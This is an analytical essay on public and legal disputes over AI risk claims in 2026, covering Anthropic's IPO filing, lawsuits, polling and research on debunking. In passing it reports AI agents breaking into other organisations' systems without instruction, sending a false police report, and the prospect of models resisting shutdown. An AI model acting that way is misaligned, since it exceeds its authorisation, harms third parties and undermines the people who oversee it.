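Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's public remarks are more alarming than the company's S-1 filing. In September 2025 he put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, which included social breakdown and severe misuse as well as extinction, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. In the S-1, the company attributed worries about existential risk to people "both within our organization" and outside it, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reported, and described models resisting shutdown as a danger of future systems. The blogger thezvi complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company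 mentioned existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot".

One innocent explanation is that the 25% is Amodei's own judgement, which the company can't substantiate in a legal document. Another is that a prospectus is the wrong place to look for such an estimate. A commentary in The State of AI pointed out that securities rules are written on the assumption that the worst outcome is financial, and that shareholders could not sue after human extinction. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) proposed a second prospectus for people who aren't investors.

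The filing also qualifies Amodei's call in September for slower AI development. The blogger thezvi reads it as saying that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that its central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, without which it expects to lose to its rivals. This fits the spokesperson's careful wording about companies pacing their releases *together*, though headlines could easily have given the impression that Anthropic was offering to slow down on its own. The newsletter writer itbb noticed the same tension in June in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, when the company filed its draft in the same week that its research institute said the world should keep the option of a pause. The writer rejected the charge of hypocrisy because Anthropic had already suffered for one of its safety positions. This probably refers to its refusal to let the Pentagon use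 its models for any lawful purpose, after which Trump told federal agencies to stop using them.

### Why a long list proves little

Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Disclosing a risk lets a company show that it warned investors if the danger comes true, and investors can sue if the company left it out. Federal law protects companies' forecasts from many such suits, but not in an initial public offering, which gives lawyers a further reason to list more risks.

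Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company like Anthropic had a 99% chance of mentioning catastrophic risk if the risk were large and a 90% chance if it were tiny. The likelihood ratio would be 1.1, so the mention would barely change the odds that the risk is large. For the same reason, an optimistic press statement that conflicts with a pessimistic risk-factor disclosure does not by itself prove deceit.

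Changes to a company's risk disclosures are more informative than their length, because boilerplate doesn't explain a revised risk rating. A news report reposted on Webull, an investment platform, describes a risk report in which Anthropic raised its risk rating for models misbehaving in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company said its existing arguments would probably still have supported "very low", but recent incidents in hacking tests had made it less certain.

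Readers can also look for a "could" about something that has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent, for telling them that its risk factors hadn't materially changed after staff had found a privacy flaw in the Google+ social network. Anthropic had already disclosed that its agents had gained access to other organisations' systems four times when it warned investors that its models could do so. A careful reader would look for those incidents near the warning.

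### Three words from xAI

When a company plays down a complaint, the comparison with its own records has to use a smaller risk, such as copyright infringement. In December 2025 the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers sued xAI and five other AI companies, accusing them of training models on pirated books. xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* (2025). A few months later xAI's new parent, SpaceX, was preparing a share sale. A Hacker News comment quotes a risk factor, apparently from SpaceX's prospectus, about the "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode of xAI's chatbot, Grok. It warns investors that both modes carry heightened risks of explicit content, misinformation, exploitative imagery made without consent and infringement of intellectual property.

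The writers complained about the books used to train the model, and the risk factor covers its output, so xAI's reply to reporters does not contradict the risk factor. But investors got a list of specific harms they could ask about, while reporters got an insult that identified no false statement. xAI has also resisted keeping a record relevant to the writers' complaint by asking a federal court to suspend AB 2013, the law on describing training data. The judge refused in March 2026, and xAI appealed.

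### When a false statement breaks the law

Investors who buy shares in an offering can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act if the registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one that it needed. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would think it important. Investors don't have to prove that the company knew about the misstatement or omission. Rule 10b-5 also covers interviews and social media posts that affect share trading, but investors who sue under it have to show that the speaker lied or was reckless.

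Pao and colleagues use an accident to explain how a regulator's records can become evidence. In October 2023 a driverless car belonging to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact. The full story came out only after California's motor-vehicle department suspended the company's permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and let key claims proceed. The judge also allowed claims over Cruise's statements about "Level 4" autonomy, which has a published engineering definition, but not over "fully driverless", which investors would have taken to mean only that no safety driver was in the car.

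Under consumer law, courts consider whether a company misled its customers. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, accusing it of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that the eight states that sued in October also blame design choices for exposing children to serious risks. In September, Florida also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

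SB 53 is the only one of these laws that deals directly with statements about catastrophe. It forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. The ban isn't limited to official documents, so a press release that rebuts a warning could break the law, and so could an exaggerated warning. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in $35 billion over the year to September 2026, or about $1 million every 15 minutes, so investors' lawsuits are a more serious threat to a company of that size.

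### The companies' warnings as evidence against them

Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They rely on executives' statements that the technology is dangerous, whereas the states accuse OpenAI of calling its product safe. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," the nonprofits write in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Their lawyer, Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, said the companies "must match their rhetoric with action", according to Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*.

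The plaintiffs invoke a California law that prohibits unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices they call unlawful, including developing superintelligence, letting AI systems improve themselves and deploying systems that hack other people's computers. They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. According to Athrappully's *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (2026), they want a judge to stop each company from developing or deploying anything more capable than its best current model.

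Their quotations need checking too. They write that the defendants "assign terrifying and intolerably high odds" to extreme devastation, but the only number in the statements they quote in their opening paragraphs is Amodei's 25%, which covers much more than extinction. Altman's remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" dates from 2015. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta only listed keeping control of superintelligence among "many important concerns".

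The quotations also show only what executives believe. As evidence of harm that has occurred, the plaintiffs describe agents that broke into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

The suit faces several obstacles:

- Since 2004, private parties have been able to use this law only if they lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss from a doctors' association in 2023, so this may be the easiest obstacle to clear.
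- The main harm hasn't happened. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' doubts that anyone can sue over a catastrophe in advance.
- No statute bans the development of superintelligence. California courts won't use the unfair competition law against conduct that legislators have expressly allowed, and the companies can argue that SB 53 allows frontier development on condition of disclosure. The plaintiffs can answer that regulating an activity is different from approving it.
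- A judge would need some way to decide whether one model is "more capable" than another, and would be holding back five companies while their foreign competitors carried on.

By 13 November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. A separate suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Some of these companies are also being sued for racing to develop AI.

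Lawsuits like the nonprofits' give companies a reason to say less. A chief executive who had never named a probability would have given the plaintiffs less to quote. They also quote a Google DeepMind safety paper, which a cautious lawyer might have cut. But silence carries legal risk too, since securities law punishes omissions and state laws require the reports. The most likely result is vaguer language. Pao and colleagues already advise companies to audit their statements for words such as "all" and "fully", and to prefer plain wording that nobody can measure against a legal definition. Judges often dismiss general claims about safety as sales talk, so the advice is legally sound, but companies that follow it will make their rebuttals harder to check.

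A company's lobbying record can also be compared with its public warnings. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies signed a letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for AI cyberattacks. In *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, Public Citizen accused them of issuing the warning while fighting safeguards. That charge needs to be checked for each company, because the signatories don't all lobby for the same things.

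### The June order and the September "hoax"

Trump's June order on AI and cybersecurity and his September talk of a "hoax" cover different risks, though critics could present them as a plain contradiction.

The order deals with hacking. The White House fact sheet lists binding directives to protect federal systems, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, a classified process for testing how well models can hack, and voluntary early access to the models that hack best. The attorney general is to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. None of the listed measures concerns an AI system that acts against its makers' wishes, so the order doesn't contradict Trump's statement that the robots won't be taking over. It would contradict his claim that "the whole thing is a hoax" only if he also meant misuse by people, and the fairer reading is that he didn't.

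But the narrow reading commits the administration to the claim that AI models can be dangerous hackers only when people direct them. After July that claim was no longer tenable, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. When a reporter asked whether AI might get out of control, Trump said he didn't worry about that and spoke of the size of the industry, according to the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, but an industry's size has no bearing on whether anyone can control its products.

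Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) records that the government suspended Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. Fear of misuse alone could explain the suspension, so it doesn't show which danger officials had in mind.

### Asking a federal agency for a correction

Someone who finds a false statement on a US agency's website has a formal but weak remedy. Congress passed the Information Quality Act in 2000 as a short section of a spending law. The Act required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, to issue guidelines on the quality and objectivity of information that agencies publish. It also required agencies to let affected people seek corrections. The person files a request that identifies the statement, explains the error and supplies better evidence. A 2019 OMB memorandum gives the agency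 120 days to answer, and any appeal goes to the same agency.

Courts have mostly declined to help people seeking corrections under the Information Quality Act. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by the Salt Institute, an industry group that disputed government claims about salt and blood pressure, ruling that the act gives nobody a legal right to accurate information.

The guidelines also exempt press releases and opinions that an agency clearly presents as opinions. Critics therefore probably can't use the guidelines to challenge Trump's posts or the June fact sheet. Walsh's Energy Department article on data centres is a closer case, because it ran as opinion but Walsh, an assistant secretary, presented its contents as "the truth". The act covers only federal agencies, so it doesn't apply to the Kansas guide. Critics have the best chance when an agency bases a rule on a wrong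 figure, because a court can then strike down the rule as arbitrary.

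## What these contests do to public understanding of risk

By autumn 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters that AI worried them. How worried they appear depends a good deal on how the question is worded, so both the industry and its critics can cite polls that support their positions.

In an AP-NORC poll from October, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% that the pace was about right and 8% that it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew had asked nearly the same question in February, and its *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly", while 16% were not sure. The three AP-NORC answers total 99%, so almost no one was counted as unsure. The comparison is rough because the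 polls were eight months apart, but it looks as if people without a view tend to approve of the present pace when a pollster presses them, while the worried group stays about the same size.

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of Americans' views on AI for Our World in Data. He left out opt-in polls, which anyone can join, because they can give absurd results. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel. In all five surveys he kept, more people were negative than positive about AI. Pew found that 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% more excited than concerned, while 37% chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac, which offered no middle answer, found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's lives and 34%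 expected more good.

Poll results vary most on questions about extinction. The most quoted figure, 73%, comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported on an online survey of 2,064 adults for Politico, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported on an Ipsos survey for ABC News and The Washington Post.

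| Survey in 2026 | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May to June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, September | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or poses a significant risk of it | 37% |
| Politico, September | The same, plus "moderate" risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Very concerned about human survival | 38% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
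| ABC, Post and Ipsos, October | High risk of extinction | 33% |

In each survey, between 27% and 38% of respondents chose the strongest answer. The larger figures also count the milder answers. Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and a person who puts the chance at one in a thousand could honestly answer "somewhat". Roser paraphrases the result as 73% believing there is a risk. That is fair, because few people worry about something they think impossible, but it doesn't show how large they think the risk is.

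Someone who wants to play down public worry about AI can cite Jain's survey, in which only 6% of voters named AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI among those two issues. Jain writes in his title that these people "don't care", but they may equally think extinction is likely in a hundred years and have more immediate worries, such as paying rent. The survey also came before the public knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

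Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing it on their own. Humans were the greater worry for 52%, and AI agents for 33%. Trump's reply that "the robots will not be taking over" therefore addresses the less common worry.

Opposition to data centres is firmer. In March, Gallup (2026) asked about 1,000 adults whether they would favour or oppose having a data centre built near them to support American AI technology. 71% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed. By comparison, 53% opposed a nuclear power station in their area. The nuclear question mentioned a benefit, electricity for the country, while the data-centre question mentioned only support for AI, which many respondents may not consider a benefit.

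### Why the trend can't grade the rebuttals

The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% by March 2026. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports this rise alongside the industry's election spending, but the rise alone doesn't show that the spending was wasted or made opinion worse.

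Neither conclusion follows, because nobody knows what the figure would have been without the campaign. The campaign lowered it by five points if it would otherwise have reached 60%, but raised it by five if it would have reached only 50%, and the polls would look the same in both cases. Public opinion may also drive the spending, since investors have more reason to pay for advertising when the public is turning against them.

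The timing of changes in public opinion makes them harder still to attribute to these contests. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows concern rising from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, but among people aged 30 and over most of the rise came in the first two years, before either of the big AI political networks existed. Some of the rise may be due to a change in the questionnaire, because in 2021 Pew opened with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". Semafor reports that in surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, attitudes improved for two years before worsening in 2026, when nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Between March and September 2026, when much of the election money was spent, Quinnipiac's figure fell from 55% to 53%, a change too small to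 distinguish from chance.

In August, The Indian Express reported Gavin Baker's charge that Dario Amodei's warnings had fed the backlash against data centres. This charge also has little evidence behind it, and what there is suggests otherwise. Opponents of local data centres told Quinnipiac in March that their main reasons were electricity costs, water and noise. People don't always know why they dislike something, but fear of superintelligence doesn't seem to be among their main reasons.

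A campaign could measure the effect of its advertising by choosing at random which towns see it first and polling all of them. Build American AI started its data-centre campaign in three states, but it picked them for political reasons, so they already differed from the others and comparing the two groups would not be a fair test.

### Corrections and the myth-and-fact format

Experimenters randomly choose who sees a message, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the message. Most experiments on corrections have dealt with politics, vaccines and climate change.

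For some years researchers feared that corrections strengthen the false beliefs they target. Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, gave students a news story with a correction stating that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion, and conservative students became more convinced that the weapons had existed. The result became famous but was hard to replicate. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that reliably strengthened the belief it targeted.

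A second fear was that myth-and-fact pages could lead readers to believe the myths they repeat, because repetition makes a statement familiar and people tend to mistake familiar statements for true ones. In 2007 Schwarz and colleagues described an experiment in which people who read a flyer on flu vaccine remembered some of the myths as facts only half an hour later. Later findings have been more favorable to the format. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments that put the myth first, put the fact first or left one of them out. The order mattered little, and giving people the correct information mattered much more.

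The red MYTH labels in the Kansas guide probably don't spread a fear of "black sludge" just by printing the words. A likelier problem is that the correction changes the wrong belief. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that talking with a chatbot that responded to people's own evidence reduced their belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the drop lasted at least two months. *Just the Facts* (2026) removes one component of that treatment at a time and compares the results with those of people who chatted about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. It also points out that the statement people rate often includes their reasons for believing the conspiracy, so a lower rating may mean only that they have dropped those reasons and still think the conspiracy is real.

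The same could happen to a resident who reads Kansas's first entry. She might stop believing that a data centre will "drain all the water", which a survey would record as a success for the guide. She might still believe that the town may have to restrict watering in August, for which the guide's own figures offer some support. Or, having read that fears about water are a myth, she could drop that belief too and end up further from the truth than when she started.

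A fall in concern is a poor measure of whether a rebuttal page has informed its readers, because people can also be persuaded of false claims, as the title of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) indicates. A useful test would be to ask readers a factual question, such as how many households would use as much water as a given site, and check whether reading the page made their answers more accurate.

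### Warning people in advance

Another approach is to describe a misleading tactic before people meet it, which psychologists call *inoculation*. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (van der Linden et al., 2017) tested this on 2,167 Americans. Telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet raised their estimate of the agreement by about 20 percentage points. Showing people a petition whose backers claimed thousands of dissenting scientists lowered it by 9 points. People who saw both messages ended about where they began. When the first message came with a short warning that some groups use misleading tactics, people who also saw the petition kept about 6.5 points of the gain. With a longer warning that explained what was wrong with the petition, they kept about 13.

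*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) applies the idea to chatbots. Some participants read a general warning before talking with a chatbot that tried to change their minds, and in the second study another group also learned the chatbot's motives. The paper does not cover what companies or campaigners say about AI's dangers.

Inoculation would transfer best to the tactics that both sides use in arguments about AI. A warning such as "Ask what total the writer is dividing by" applies equally to the Kansas guide and to the litres that Karen Hao's source mislabelled. Inoculation transfers badly when somebody uses it to discredit the other side in general. A message that tells readers to expect "fear-mongering" before they hear from Coxon has the same structure as a public-health warning about tobacco advertising, and it would presumably work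 whether or not he was right.

### Balance, disagreement and motives

Giving two sides equal space misleads people when the experts aren't evenly split. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017) showed Americans climate coverage that gave contrarians as much space as climate scientists. Its main harm was to lower their estimate of how much scientists agree. The consensus in that case was real and easy to measure.

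Almost none of this applies to extinction from AI, because experts are divided and there is no consensus to distort. Some of them haven't engaged with each other's arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of *instrumental convergence*, the argument that systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power and resist shutdown. An article that quotes Geoffrey Hinton against Yann LeCun therefore gives a fair picture of the field. It is misleading to set thermal images of hot turbines against a mayor's assurance about how many are running, because the images can settle the question.

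Coverage can also mislead by dividing people into two opposing camps. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) trace the rivalry between researchers who study present harms, such as discrimination, and those who study loss of control. They argue that the two groups support many of the same policies and that plenty of people fit neither. A legislator who hears only about the dispute may think experts agree on nothing, when most on both sides want stronger oversight.

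Attacks on motives seem to work very well. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists*, Barnes and colleagues (2018) showed scientific claims to 439 college students and then 199 other adults. Each claim came with an attack on the evidence, on the scientist behind it, or on both. Attacks on the scientist could lower belief in the claim as much as attacks on the evidence did. Alleging a conflict of interest lowered belief about as much as alleging outright fraud. That is out of proportion, because a scientist with industry funding may still have done sound work, while invented data are no evidence at all.

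Readers in that experiment didn't know the scientists and had no reason to distrust them beforehand. AI executives start with less trust. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. David Sacks's accusation that Anthropic is seeking regulatory capture may therefore reduce trust in Amodei less than it would reduce trust in a university researcher, because he has less to lose. The accusation may also reduce trust in researchers with no company behind them, which would be the greater harm, but this is a guess because the experiment didn't test it.

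### What warnings about AI do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three experiments to directly test the charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in 2024. Some read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

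Reading the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first study and 0.25 in the third, about 7% and 6% of the scale's length. Concern about immediate harms stayed higher than concern about extinction in every group. The evidence on whether the headlines distract from immediate harms was less clear than the paper's title suggests. In the second study, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was close to significant after correction for multiple hypotheses. In the larger third study, they rated it 0.11 points higher, and the reported statistics are hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2, so the second study's result was probably due to chance.

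This is good evidence about individual readers on the day they read something, but the original complaint was about regulators, academics and funders. Bristow and colleagues describe critics of the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, who feared that extinction talk would draw these groups away from harms already happening. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes the same distinction and leaves open the question of funding and regulatory attention. An experiment with five headlines can't show where a foundation will spend its money. The experiment also doesn't test Nicolas Kayser-Bril's argument about the European Commission, so that argument still lacks evidence.

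Longer texts change people's views more, at least for an hour. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 people read excerpts from three articles on the catastrophic dangers of AI. Afterwards, the readers thought worse of AI's effect on society. The researchers put the evidence for a change at about 147,000 to 1. Like a likelihood ratio, this figure measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change. The readers also had less faith in safety testing, but that result is less certain because the questions asked before and after were different. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they changed their views about humans losing control of AI, a topic closer to the articles' subject. In the main part of the study, with 718 other readers, describing AI in human terms ("how they think") rather than mechanical ones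 made little or no difference.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a larger shift in a less typical group: 89 people who answered the same questions before and after a Harvard event in March 2026 about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among newcomers to the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. The participants had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. Still, a 20-point rise in one evening suggests that many of the original estimates had little basis.

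None of these experiments varied the named source of the message. Researchers could easily do so by attributing the same paragraph on cooling water to Google, the Kansas Department of Commerce or a university hydrologist, then checking which group of readers came closest to the right figure. None of them showed people a real AI rebuttal page either, so the effects of the Kansas guide or the White House's fact sheets on readers' beliefs can only be inferred from research on vaccines and climate change.

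### Reading "more than 10% within the next decade"

People have trouble with probabilities even when no one is trying to mislead them. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient. When they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing violence, 21% refused. When they read that 20 of every 100 similar patients would, 41% refused. The risk is the same, but the second wording makes people picture the twenty violent patients. People also misread probabilities expressed in words. In a study across 24 countries, Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that readers took phrases such as "very likely" in UN climate reports to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended, and that printing the numbers beside the phrases helped.

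Evan Hubinger estimates that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade, a judgement with no published calculation behind it. As a frequency, this means that of 100 imagined worlds that start out like ours in September 2026, more than ten have no people left in September 2036. A 10% chance over a decade is also equivalent to a steady annual rate of about 1.05%, or one in 95. The frequency sounds worse, so a campaigner would choose it, while someone who wanted to calm people down would choose the annual rate.

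The annual rate also doesn't show how the risk changes over time. Hubinger thinks current models pose little risk. If the risk were zero until 2031 and then steady, a ten-year total of 10% would mean 0% a year for the first five years and 2.1% a year for the next five.

The table removes one condition at a time, as a headline or a reply might, and shows what a sensible reader would then conclude.

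| What is left of the claim | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|
| One Anthropic researcher judges that AI, mainly through systems nobody has built yet, is more than 10% likely to kill all humans by September 2036 | This is an informed opinion, and the risk this year may be tiny |
| The same, without the unbuilt systems | Today's chatbots carry a risk of about 1% a year |
| The same, without the date | It depends on the date the reader supplies: about 2.4% a year if it is the end of 2030, about 0.1% if it is a century away |
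| The same, without the researcher | Somebody has measured this |
| The same, without "more than" | The true figure is near 10%, and 30% is out of the question |
| AI could kill all humans | Anything from one in a million to near certainty |
| AI will kill all humans | A prediction that will be plainly false if anyone is alive to check it |

The third row has already happened. Tom's Hardware moved Hubinger's deadline to the end of the decade, which more than doubled the implied annual risk. Software may speed up this process. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), researchers put texts about artificial sweeteners through a long chain of AI rewrites, then showed people either the originals or the final versions. The rewrites made cautious language more assertive, and readers found them more credible and convincing, although their intentions to act didn't change to match.

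Both sides gain from the claim in the last row because it frightens people more than the claim in the first row and is far easier to rebut. Pull the Plug's "None of that has come to pass" is an example of such a rebuttal from an unexpected source.

The polls also can't show whether the public is more or less worried than Hubinger, because neither Quinnipiac's question nor the answers reported by the other three surveys include a date. If a pollster asked people for the chance, from 0 to 100, that AI will have killed everyone by 2036, some answers would be wild, but they could at least be compared with Hubinger's.
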